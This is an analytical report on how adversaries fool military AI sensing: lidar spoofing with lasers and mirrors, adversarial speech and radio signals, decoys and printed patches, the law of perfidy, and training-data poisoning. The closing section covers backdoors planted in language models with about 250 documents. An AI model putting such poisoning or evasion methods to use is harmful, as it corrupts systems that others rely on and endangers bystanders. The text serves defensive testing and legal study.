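The natural response is to navigate without satellites. Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones now carry a system called Susanin, which Ukraine's military intelligence described in October 2026. Like the navigation software on Ukrainian drones, it matches the camera's view against stored pictures of the terrain. According to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said ordinary Google images are enough for basic orientation. Russia had already used similar technology on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

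Beskrestnov added that electronic warfare does not affect a drone that navigates by terrain images. That is true of its navigation, but its radio may still be vulnerable. In the same month he showed small modems that can relay communications to Russian drones over Ukraine, and those links can be jammed. The upgraded Geran-4 also keeps its satellite receiver, so its software has to select which position to use when the receiver and the terrain images give different ones.

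Camera navigation gives Red a reason to change how the ground looks. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports Beskrestnov's warning that Ukraine may have to reconsider blackouts, starting with road and highway lights, if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. Red can black out an area without knowing how the software matches camera images to stored pictures. Snow, fog and the change of seasons also make the ground look different from those pictures. Stanovych adds that Russia is now studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would not depend on the view.

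### Lasers and interference against cameras and lidar

A bright laser shone into a camera overloads part of the picture. Many cameras read their picture row by row, so a rapidly flickering laser can brighten some rows and not others, leaving stripes. An operator would see the white blotch or stripes and know that something is wrong, but software may just fail to detect a truck in the picture. Both effects need accurate aim. A beam that spreads by one milliradian is 40 centimetres wide at 400 metres, and a drone carrying the camera across it at 100 km/h would leave it in 14 milliseconds. Aiming is easier from the truck under attack, because the drone flies straight at it.

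Strong radio waves can also disturb a camera by inducing voltages in the wiring between its chip and the computer, which then reads altered pixels. The waves weaken with distance and a metal housing blocks much of them, so on a supply road this attack probably matters less than the laser.

Lidar is easier to attack with precision because it measures distance by timing its own laser pulses. Anyone with a laser of the same wavelength can send pulses that the lidar registers as real reflections. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the crudest version of this attack, in which the attacker's laser fires far more often than the lidar's. Nearly every measurement then includes several false reflections, and the lidar's 3D picture becomes almost random noise. Earlier defences did not prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. The paper proposes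 reconstructing the scene from the full light signal that the sensor recorded before software reduced it to points. The noisy points alone no longer contain the scene, so retraining on them could not recover it.

A subtler attack corrupts a vehicle's estimate of its own position instead of hiding an object. Many robots find their position by matching each lidar scan against a map. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers aimed false pulses at real ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical traffic lane, in all three popular matching programs they tested. Such attacks tend to fail where the surroundings have many distinct features, because enough true points remain to match the map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by changing the false points over time, which misled the matching step even in city streets and indoors.

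They also found a workable defence using inertial sensors, which most robots already have. These sensors measure acceleration and turning, and adding up the readings gives an estimate of the robot's movement without any outside signal. If the lidar shows a sideways jump of four metres while the inertial sensors show straight motion, the software can reject the lidar reading. The method detected the attacks and kept the position error small. Inertial estimates drift over time, so the check works best against sudden changes.

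Red can spoof lidar without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beam. If a mirror stands 10 metres away and reflects the beam onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the light travels 15 metres before it turns back. The lidar calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it reports a wall 5 metres behind the mirror. If the mirror reflects the beam into the sky, nothing returns, and the lidar misses any object behind the mirror. Controlled outdoor and laboratory-style experiments confirmed this geometry and disrupted object detection in Autoware, a widely used self-driving program. Someone looking only at the lidar's points would be fooled, even though the mirror is visible at the scene.

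The damage from a sensor attack depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how attacks on self-driving cars spread from the sensor to the steering. Removing an object from the lidar's view led to a collision only if the car relied mainly on lidar when combining its sensors, the attack continued without much interruption, and the hidden object was close and moving. Keeping a laser on a moving robot for that long is hard, but a mirror at a narrow crossing needs no aiming. On the Ukrainian front, lidar attacks matter mainly for ground robots, since the cheap strike drones described so far rely on cameras.

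### Intercepted speech

Red is in its strongest position when Blue listens to Red's radio traffic. Blue chooses what to record, but Red produces the signal and can alter it before transmission without knowing where Blue's receivers are. The only constraint is that Red's own listeners must still understand the message.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of doing this by measuring how often a public speaker-identification network named the right person in recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

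| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Sampling rate reduced by 10 percent | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Reducing it by a tenth did more than four times as much damage as the optimised attack, and the RAND team reports that people can't hear the change. The damage may occur because the network processes every recording as if it had the same rate. If it reads 14,400 measurements per second as 16,000, every frequency in the voice appears 11 percent too high, while an ordinary player set to the new rate reproduces the voice correctly. Whatever the cause, Red needs no copy of Blue's model to use this attack.

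The comparison was somewhat unfair to the optimised attack. Carlini and Wagner designed it to make speech-to-text software write a phrase of the attacker's choice, and RAND used it against software for a different task. It worked well on its intended task. The team imperceptibly altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating", and the software wrote "continue forward". But the attack needs complete knowledge of the model and isn't reliable over the air. When the team sent altered and unaltered clips through a small radio, the received sound was too noisy for the software to transcribe either.

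Blue can easily counter the sampling trick by training on recordings at many rates or by converting everything to the lowest rate. It can also look for traces of tampering. In a statistical comparison, the quiet, noisy and slowed recordings formed separate groups, while those with the optimised attack were much harder to tell from normal speech. The simple methods therefore work better at first, but the optimised one might last longer if Red could get it to survive transmission. FAKEBOB, a later attack that needs only queries to the model, succeeded over the air in 70 to 100 percent of tests and carried over to other models in 34 to 68 percent. Those tests mostly took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, conditions very different from those of an intercepted field radio.

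### Classifiers of radio signals

Blue can also learn from a transmission it can't understand. Radios carry data by varying a wave's strength, frequency or timing in a set pattern, called modulation. Recognising the modulation, which neural networks now do automatically, helps to identify the type of radio.

A small change to the signal can make such a network err because the effects add up over many measurements. Suppose a simplified classifier's score is a sum over 1,024 measurements, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If Red changes every measurement by a tiny amount *ε* in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,024 × 0.01 × *ε*, or about 10*ε*. Random noise of the same size pushes the score up as often as down, and its typical total effect is only √1,024 × 0.01 × *ε*, or about 0.3*ε*. The computed change is 32 times as effective. Real networks are not simple sums,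 but *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) gives the same basic explanation: the boundaries they learn between classes are fragile, and a small, well-chosen change moves a signal across them.

*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) studies a situation an army would face, in which a sender alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper's network misidentifies the modulation. The sender keeps the change small in both the waveform and the frequency spectrum, so a human analyst who looked at either would see an almost normal signal. Red would have most of the access this attack requires, but would still need a stand-in for Blue's network.

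The researchers used only the cleanest signals in the evaluation, those with 63 times as much power as the background noise. A distant listening post would often receive a much weaker signal, and hills, buildings and the receiver's own electronics would also distort it. A tiny change computed at the transmitter may not survive this, a difficulty RAND also met with speech. Noise also makes the classifier less accurate in general, so a weak signal may protect Red without any computed change.

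Defences are still developing. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (October 2026) describes a method that cleans the signal before classification, and cites several earlier methods that try to restore the original signal or detect tampering. Blue can test such a defence fairly only if the attacker in the test knows about it and adapts. Red can also change how it uses its radios instead of altering the waveform, by transmitting less often or using a commercial type that thousands of civilians also use.

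## Decoys and objects made to look like targets

Most of the measures described so far help Red hide. Red can also try to cause false positives, making Blue's detector report targets that aren't there so that Blue wastes attention and drones on them. Zhang and colleagues named this as Red's other option in their RAND study but left it for future work, citing limited resources and time and their sponsor's preference. Since then, armies have put out many dummies but published almost no measurements of them. Researchers have published measurements, but of patterns that no army is known to have used.

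| What Red makes | What a person sees | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic dummy, such as an inflatable tank | A tank | Both armies in Ukraine use them; no published detector scores |
| A computed pattern that a detector reports as a vehicle or person | An odd poster | Experiments, mostly within a few metres |
| A civilian object or Blue vehicle altered so that a detector reports an enemy target | The object as it is | Scenarios by lawyers and analysts, and laboratory objects |

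### Dummies in the war in Ukraine

Decoys worked on people long before anyone used neural networks. Finabel (2025), an association of European armies, quotes a US Army manual on American trials in the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and deception greatly reduced the number of correct attacks on targets, particularly when the plan included decoys.

In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden copies of HIMARS, the American rocket launchers that Russia was hunting. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) cites Washington Post reporting that Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. In a report reprinted by the Press Herald, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said the dummies could explain the inflated claims. In 2024 a Russian drone crew lost sight of a real M270 launcher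 and then believed it had found the vehicle again among trees. Kyiv Post reports that Russia fired an Iskander missile worth about $3 million at an inflatable instead, though the identification comes from a Czech blogger.

As far as anyone has reported, the Russians relied on people watching video in the HIMARS and M270 cases. These cases therefore provide little evidence about automated detectors, but a detector trained on photographs of real launchers would probably mistake a good copy for a real one, because the copy has the same outline and parts.

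Russia now uses dummies on a large scale too. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defence systems on sale in Chinese and Russian online shops, some of the aircraft for a few hundred dollars. One Chinese manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that imitate the heat and radio emissions of the real equipment. It also sells inflatable hangars with a heat signature, which suggest that something valuable is inside and leave Blue with no vehicle to inspect. These claims come from the seller, and nobody has published a test of them. The often-quoted import figure of ten billion roubles doesn't show how many dummies Russia imports, because the same customs code covers sports and camping goods. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) also reports growing Chinese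 deliveries.

Some dummies are crude. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* notes that Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at their bases. A painted aircraft has no height, so it casts no shadow and looks wrong from the side. Other dummies are meant to be found. In December 2026, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons standing in plain view near real ones that the Russians had hidden much better. A drone crew that finds the dummy may stop looking before it finds the real weapon.

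Russian troops have dressed mannequins as air defence teams at roadside positions in occupied Ukraine, the clearest sign that Red has started to design dummies to fool software. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+ called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and engage targets by themselves. This is plausible, since a person watching for half a minute would notice that nobody moves. But it is still a guess about Russian intentions, and nobody has reported a drone hitting a mannequin.

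Maurin (2026), who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, describes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* how a fake radio call drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker. He also proposes that deception would affect automated classifiers, but says he has not observed this. The admission is unusually frank, since he now runs a company that makes decoys and has reason to praise them.

His best evidence is about cost and comes from air attacks. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones into its attacks on Ukrainian cities. They carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that works like a corner reflector, so a small foam drone gives a radar echo like that of an armed one. According to media reports, decoys make up half of some attacks. Each costs less than $10,000. If Ukraine fires a $500,000 missile at one, it spends at least fifty times as much as Russia did. If it sends a $2,500 Sting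 interceptor drone, it may spend only a quarter as much. The cost of being fooled therefore depends mostly on what Blue shoots with.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a mock night battle at China's Zhurihe training ground, where one side hid its artillery among decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected these false targets, and firing at them revealed the positions of the attackers' guns. More than half of those guns had been counted as destroyed when the umpires stopped the exercise. The account comes from the winning commander and does not separate the software's errors from those of the officers using it.

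### Patterns that only a detector takes for a target

Unlike a dummy, a computed pattern doesn't have to resemble the real thing, because the attacker optimises it to raise the detector's score for a class. Camouflage designers use the same method to lower the score. *APRICOT* (2019) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 such patterns printed as patches, taken indoors and outdoors by many photographers. The patches look like colourful posters to a person, but they were designed to make three detectors trained on COCO report objects that did not exist.

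In *PapMOT* (2025), researchers wore printed patches in front of a tracking system. The detector drew an extra box where there was no person, and its box around the real person became much less accurate. The patches also worked on a detector the researchers had not used to design them. Distance is the main obstacle, as with textures that hide vehicles. The researchers give a working range of 0.8 to 3.1 metres for one patch, with patches 40 to 100 centimetres wide. Unless the camera zooms in, a patch at 400 metres would have to be 52 metres wide to fill as much of the picture as a 40-centimetre patch does at 3.1 metres.

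Repeated looks, which make hiding difficult, help Red here. Suppose a pattern on the ground triggers a false box in only 5 percent of independent looks, and a passing drone gets 16 looks. The chance of at least one false box is

1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56

or 56 percent. Red can therefore use a pattern that fails nearly all the time. Blue can remove most of this advantage by waiting for three detections before it raises an alert, which cuts the chance to about 4 percent. A real truck that the detector finds in 90 percent of looks passes that test easily. An inflatable truck passes it too, since it looks like a truck in every frame.

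### Civilian objects and Blue's own vehicles

In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled "rifle" from many angles, with about 90 percent confidence. Kwik (2024) opens *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of such deceptions, with the turtle. He imagines an opponent who makes an autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of soldiers, and a system that mistakes its own side's tanks for the enemy's. Nobody has documented either error in a war.

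An attacker who wants a harmless object to look like a target needs one particular wrong answer from the detector, which is harder than getting just any wrong answer. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) measured the difference with printed patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats. Patches made with full knowledge of the detector hid the boat from one detector in 6 of 33 pictures and from a larger one in 8 of 35. None of the patches changed the label to a harmless type of vessel. By the calculation used earlier for the printed decals, no success in 33 independent attempts means a true rate of at most about 9 percent. The test covered disguise as something harmless, and nobody has published an equivalent test for making a harmless object look hostile from a drone's distance.

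Red also has no access to Blue's vehicles, so it can't put a pattern on them. Kwik thinks Red would probably need a backdoor planted in the training data, because Blue would soon notice its weapons attacking one another if no special trigger were needed.

Red may endanger civilians without wanting to. Kwik distinguishes an opponent who wants civilians hit from one who doesn't care where Blue's shots go as long as they miss him. His historical example is Britain's false intelligence reports in the Second World War, which led Germany to bomb residential districts by mistake. Presumably the British only wanted the bombs to miss their real targets.

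### What false alarms cost Blue

Even without deception, real targets are rare among the objects a detector scans. Suppose an area contains 20 real military vehicles and 10,000 look-alikes, such as sheds, farm machinery and delivery vans. The detector finds 90 percent of the real vehicles and wrongly reports 0.5 percent of the look-alikes. It then raises 18 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 26 percent of its alerts are correct. If Red adds 100 dummies and the detector reports 80 percent of them, it raises 80 more false alerts, and the share of correct alerts falls to 12 percent.

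Blue's usual remedy is to raise the confidence threshold. Suppose this lowers the detection rate to 70 percent for real vehicles and 60 percent for dummies, and lowers the false alarm rate on look-alikes to 0.1 percent. Without dummies, 14 of 24 alerts (58 percent) are now real, a great improvement. With dummies, only 14 of 84 alerts (17 percent) are real, because a good dummy scores nearly as high as a real vehicle and no threshold separates the two.

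Blue therefore has to rely on human reviewers. At two minutes an alert, one reviewer needs a little over two hours for the 68 alerts without dummies and almost five hours for the 148 with them. A reviewer who has only two hours and takes alerts in random order will look at about 16 of the 18 real vehicles if there are no dummies, and about 7 if there are. This loss occurs even if the reviewer recognises every dummy at once.

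The table shows the results if there is time to review everything, assuming that reviewers approve 90 percent of real vehicles, 40 percent of realistic dummies, 5 percent of look-alikes and 5 percent of computed patterns, which look nothing like a vehicle to a person.

| Scenario | Alerts | Share real | Strikes approved | Share of strikes on real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 68 | 26% | 19 | 87% |
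| 100 computed patterns, 80% reported | 148 | 12% | 23 | 71% |
| 100 realistic dummies, 80% reported | 148 | 12% | 51 | 32% |

The detector responds the same way to realistic dummies and to patterns, and Blue spends the same time reviewing them. With review, however, the dummies draw 32 of Blue's munitions and the patterns draw 4. If Blue fires without review, the patterns work as well as the dummies and are cheaper to move. Red's best choice therefore depends on whether a person checks Blue's targets, as it does when Red paints stripes on a truck.

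A dummy can also be useful after Blue has recognised it. Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatable vehicles, told Forces News that drones have made dummies easier to spot but that a recognised fake still spreads doubt, especially if Red later moves it. Even if reviewers reject every shed and van, the remaining alerts are for 18 real vehicles and 80 dummies, and an operator who has learned that about four in five "tanks" are rubber will hesitate over the real ones too.

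Red may ultimately want Blue to stop using the system. Zhang and colleagues expected false positives to overwhelm Blue's staff and force Blue to ignore its AI. Kwik describes an opponent who causes errors of any kind, solely to make a commander lose confidence in the system and withdraw it. *Adversarial Attacks*, a Canadian policy text, similarly says that intelligence analysts can correct a single deceptive image, but repeated ones may damage trust in the whole collection system. Users can distrust even a detector that works as designed, because at these rates most of its alerts are wrong even on a quiet day.

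### How retraining can create the error

Blue can train its detector to recognise a dummy or a new paint scheme by adding labelled pictures of it to the training data. Maurin expects any given decoy to stop working once this is done, though a dummy that Blue's annotators label as real would train the next model to treat it as real. Retraining can also cause new errors. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares told Modern Ghana that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building.

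A simplified detector shows how this happens. Suppose it adds up evidence, starting from −4. A truck's shape adds 6, and a van's more ordinary box shape adds 3. Unfamiliar stripes subtract 2.5. The detector converts the total *t* into a score with

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*))

A plain truck has a total of 2 and scores 0.88, while a striped one has a total of −0.5 and scores 0.38. The engineers now add thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The retrained detector could learn to ignore stripes, which would raise the striped truck's score back to 0.88. But if every striped object in the training set is a truck, training rewards the detector for treating stripes as evidence of a truck. The last column assumes that stripes now add 5.

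| Object | Before retraining | Stripes ignored | Stripes count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Striped truck | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| Civilian van with a striped logo | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Striped market awning | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

Real networks don't add up four numbers, but training pushes them toward the same error of mistaking striped objects for trucks. The engineers would see only improvement if they tested on trucks alone. To prevent the error, they have to add other striped objects to the training data, such as awnings, vans, road barriers and zebra crossings, labelled as background.

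Retraining can be a bad trade even when it works, because it can also increase false alarms. Suppose Red has striped ten of its 20 trucks, and Blue's detector finds 90 percent of the plain trucks but only 40 percent of the striped ones. It also mistakes 0.5 percent of 10,000 look-alikes for trucks, so Blue gets 63 alerts, 13 of them for real trucks. Retraining restores the detection rate on striped trucks to 90 percent but doubles the false alarm rate to 1 percent. Blue now gets 118 alerts, 18 of them for real trucks. The five extra trucks come with 50 extra false alarms, some of which may be civilian vans.

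A defence that works differently has a related side effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared programs that find a printed patch in an image and remove it before the detector runs. One of them, PAD, did well on digital images but worse than many others on photographs of real printed patches. It tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detection errors. A program that erases people from the picture is particularly dangerous in a weapon whose operators use that picture to check for bystanders.

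### Ruses, perfidy and shields

The law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other, and its main treaty on the conduct of fighting, Additional Protocol I of 1977, permits ruses of war that break no other rule. An inflatable tank is a textbook ruse, and on most views a pattern that makes a detector report a tank in an empty field is one too. Kwik cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" among lawful ruses. In *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), published on Articles of War, the blog of the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, National University of Singapore researcher Samuel White likewise compares such measures to camouflage.

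Perfidy is a narrower category. Article 37 of the protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by leading him to believe that the law obliges him to spare someone and then betraying that belief. Examples include feigning surrender and attacking from a vehicle marked with a red cross. Using a dummy tank is not perfidy, because the dummy is meant to draw an attack rather than to appear legally protected. The prohibition matters when Red disguises a weapon as something the law protects.

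Lawyers disagree about whether Red can commit perfidy against a machine. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read Article 37 as covering only human opponents. On that view software only executes its program and has no confidence to betray, though the case changes if Red's disguise leads an operator to call off a strike. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), which he wrote with White and Dora Velenczei, argues for a broader reading. It imagines uncrewed vehicles that transmit humanitarian identification codes, pass an AI surveillance system as a medical convoy, and then launch drones that kill soldiers. The surveillance system has no beliefs, but it withheld fire because its designers had built it to obey the law, and the three lawyers treat that as reliance in a functional sense.

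Their strongest reason is that if the law allowed this trick, the armies that taught their systems to respect medical vehicles would be the easiest to attack and would have an incentive to remove that restraint. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) gives the same rationale for protecting emblems at all, because without that protection every protected person could be an attacker in disguise. The narrower reading is closer to the wording of the treaty, which refers to belief and confidence. The functional reading better protects the people the rule exists for, and the three lawyers limit it to deliberate deception by a system's designers or operators.

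That limit matters for camouflage. If Red wants to hide its truck, it may not care or even know whether Blue's detector labels the truck "background" or "ambulance". Kwik finds an intention to abuse the law much easier to establish when Red aims for the protected label. The boat experiment suggests that printed patterns seldom produce the harmless label an attacker has chosen. Imitating a transponder code would be far easier to do and to recognise as perfidy.

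Human shielding means using civilians or other protected persons to deter an attack on a military target. Kwik's first instinct is that Red would not be shielding if it fooled a detector into counting dozens of nonexistent civilians on a roof and Blue cancelled a strike as a result, because nobody would be in danger. He accepts that lawyers could argue either way. A dummy rocket launcher in a schoolyard would instead attract fire to civilians, and Red would have to answer for its duty to take constant care to spare them.

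### Who answers when a deceived system strikes civilians

An attacker must verify its targets, take feasible precautions and refrain from strikes that would cause excessive civilian harm. The traditional view is that these duties stay with Blue because Blue launched the weapon, and a strike that misses because of a ruse is still Blue's attack. On this view, Blue should not field a system that an opponent can easily turn on bystanders.

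Only the attacker has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If the law treats Red's pattern as a countermeasure rather than an attack, Red has to take constant care but doesn't have to make that calculation. Blue can't make it if the pattern is invisible to people. Each side could then blame the other for any civilian deaths.

The Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding expert text, ties responsibility to control and intention. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, describes a "parry", in which a defender only pushes violence away from its intended object. He would treat the defender as an attacker only if the defender chooses what the weapon hits instead. Kwik would extend responsibility to harm that Red can reasonably foresee. The table applies the manual and Kwik's proposal to a pattern that misleads Blue's weapon.

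| Red's state of mind | Who has the attacker's duties: Oslo Manual | Who has them: Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the weapon to hit Blue's own forces | Red | Red |
| Wants it to hit civilians | Red, unlawfully | Red, unlawfully |
| Wants it to strike indiscriminately | Red | Red, if harm is foreseeable |
| Foresees indiscriminate strikes without wanting them | Blue, though Red may breach its duty of care | Red |
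| Cannot foresee what the weapon will do | Blue, by implication | Blue |

The two positions differ on the fourth row. Kwik's argument for changing the rule depends on patterns that no reasonable operator could notice, so it is much weaker for an inflatable tank, which Blue can inspect with a second drone. His proposal would also burden Red, the weaker side, with an attacker's duties for the failures of a weapon it didn't build, and Red seldom knows Blue's software well enough to foresee those failures.

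Blue keeps some duties under every version. It must monitor its systems, intervene when they endanger civilians, and make them resistant to foreseeable deceptions. It also cannot excuse an unlawful strike by citing Red's breach. After the zebra trucks, stripes are clearly foreseeable. If a detector retrained on those trucks flags a striped delivery van and Blue fires without checking, Blue would find it hard to blame Red, which only painted its own trucks. An army that knows from the alert arithmetic that three quarters of its alerts are wrong can also hardly treat an alert alone as confirmation of a target.

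### What testing could detect

Testers can easily miss this problem if their test set contains as many targets as non-targets. With 20 real vehicles and 20 look-alikes, the detector in the example would be right in more than 99 percent of its alerts, but with the 10,000 look-alikes in the field, it is right in 26 percent. A useful test report therefore gives the false alarm rate on ordinary civilian scenes and the number of look-alikes Blue expects where it will use the system.

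Testers can also easily check for side effects of retraining by running the old and new versions on the same civilian scenes, including objects that carry the pattern Blue has just trained on. If the new version reports none of 600 different striped civilian objects as trucks, the true rate of this error is below 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Hundreds of frames of the same van would not support this estimate because they are not independent tests.

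Tests of dummies should include the people who review the alerts. Inflatables are cheap enough to buy, and a trial can mix them with real vehicles, heat some of them, and give reviewers a realistic number of alerts and too little time. Testers should record how many munitions the crew would have used on dummies. Defense One reports that a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its training in August 2023, and calls for American forces to include them in every major exercise. Testers should also adapt the dummies to new detection methods. *When appearance and motion disagree* proposes comparing an object's label with how it moves, which would expose a dummy tank that never drives, but Gauss already advertises inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

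A test can find only the deceptions that someone thought to include. Kwik points out that a commander acting in good faith could review and approve a system that contains a backdoor. The three lawyers raise the same problem for the reviews of new weapons that the protocol requires, and do not resolve how a review should account for an opponent who manipulates what the system recognises.

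## Shaping the data an opponent collects with its own sensors

Red's trucks, dummies and paint schemes also appear in the video that Blue uses to train its next detector. Red can therefore try to steer that training by choosing what it shows Blue's cameras. Researchers have shown many times that a small number of planted pictures can corrupt a model, but in nearly all of their experiments the attacker chose the pictures and either wrote the labels or edited the pixels. On a battlefield, Blue chooses and labels the pictures.

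### How planted examples change a model

Training searches for the weights that give the smallest average error over all the examples:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*) / *n*

If the detector gives an object the score *s* for "truck", a common loss is −log(*s*) when the label is "truck" and −log(1 − *s*) when it is not. Suppose 100 training pictures show a shape under a tarpaulin, 90 of them carry the label "truck", and the network can't tell them apart. The average loss over these pictures is

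−0.9 × log(*s*) − 0.1 × log(1 − *s*)

which is smallest at *s* = 0.9. For any group of lookalikes, the best score is the share of them that carry the label "truck".

Now suppose Red gets 100 more pictures into the set, all showing earth mounds under the same kind of tarpaulin, and Blue correctly labels them as background. The share of trucks falls to 90 in 200, so the best score falls to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector stops reporting covered trucks. The planted pictures have moved the decision boundary, which separates what the detector reports from what it ignores. A real network would also use other differences between a truck and a mound, so the effect would usually be smaller.

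Pictures of uncovered trucks hardly affect this result. Even if Blue added a million of them, the best score for covered shapes would still be 0.45, so planted pictures can matter even when they are a tiny share of the data.

In mislabelled poisoning, the label is wrong, such as when a picture of a truck is marked as farm machinery. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, and the harm comes from the selection of pictures, as with the mounds, or from small changes to their pixels. An attacker can plant a backdoor either way. The trigger can be a pattern pasted into a digital image or a real object in front of the camera. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example by Gu and colleagues, whose traffic sign model classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

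An attacker who plants fewer pictures needs a more conspicuous trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this tradeoff for a model simple enough to solve exactly. If the model can only reweigh fixed features, cutting the planted share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it learns its own features, as modern detectors do, the trigger needs to be only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times as strong. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes in either case. The analysis assumes that the attacker also changes the labels.

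### What the attackers needed in experiments with images

*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment most like Red's problem. The researchers bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about $3.50, filmed volunteers wearing it, and drew boxes around everyone in the pictures except the wearer. Training on about 500 of these pictures, roughly 3 percent of the training set, made three single-pass detectors ignore people in that shirt. The backdoored YOLOv3 had an mAP of 86.1 on ordinary pictures, against 86.2 for a clean version, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

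The camera was never more than about ten metres from the wearer, and the detector found the wearer again whenever the bear was out of view. Attack success rates against Faster R-CNN were usually below 5 percent until the researchers also changed its training procedure, which Red has no way to do.

Other studies measured how a backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned training data. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) put the trigger on a T-shirt. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was an arrangement of objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) tested a digital pattern on a model that classifies tiny photographs.

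| Trigger and model | Planted share of the training set | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-bought T-shirt, three detectors | About 3% | 90–100% of frames, averaged by type of scene |
| T-shirt trigger, YOLOv5 | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | 58%, 78%, 85%, 86% |
| Umbrella held overhead, YOLOv3 | 0.9% | Levels off above this share |
| Digital pattern, image classifier | 0.1% (50 pictures) | 92%, or 19–27% against three defences |

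Attacks with correct labels are much harder. Dao and colleagues trained a face recognition model on ten volunteers and tried to make it mistake one person in sunglasses for another. In the simplest version, they added ordinary, correctly labelled photographs of the second person wearing the sunglasses, which made up 5 or 10 percent of that person's pictures. The attack never worked for four of the five pairs of people. For the fifth pair, it worked 35 percent of the time when the added photographs made up 5 percent and 81.5 percent of the time when they made up 10 percent. But that pair had a 26 percent error rate before the poisoning, probably because the second person's own glasses resembled the sunglasses.

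The version that worked reliably, with success rates of 85 to 100 percent, required altering the pixels of the training photographs, which Red can't do to footage on Blue's servers. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that needs 0.05 percent of the data or less, but it depends on a trigger pattern computed with a stand-in model. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more planted data and succeed less often.

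Some triggers may already exist by accident, like the glasses in the fifth pair. Wenger (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched popular photo collections for objects that often appear together and found some that could act as triggers once someone relabelled the pictures. Unlike Red, Blue can search its own data for such coincidences.

### The 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred were not enough. The 250 documents worked at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of planted text needed therefore fell as the training data grew,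 to 0.00016 percent at 13 billion weights.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned finished models. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

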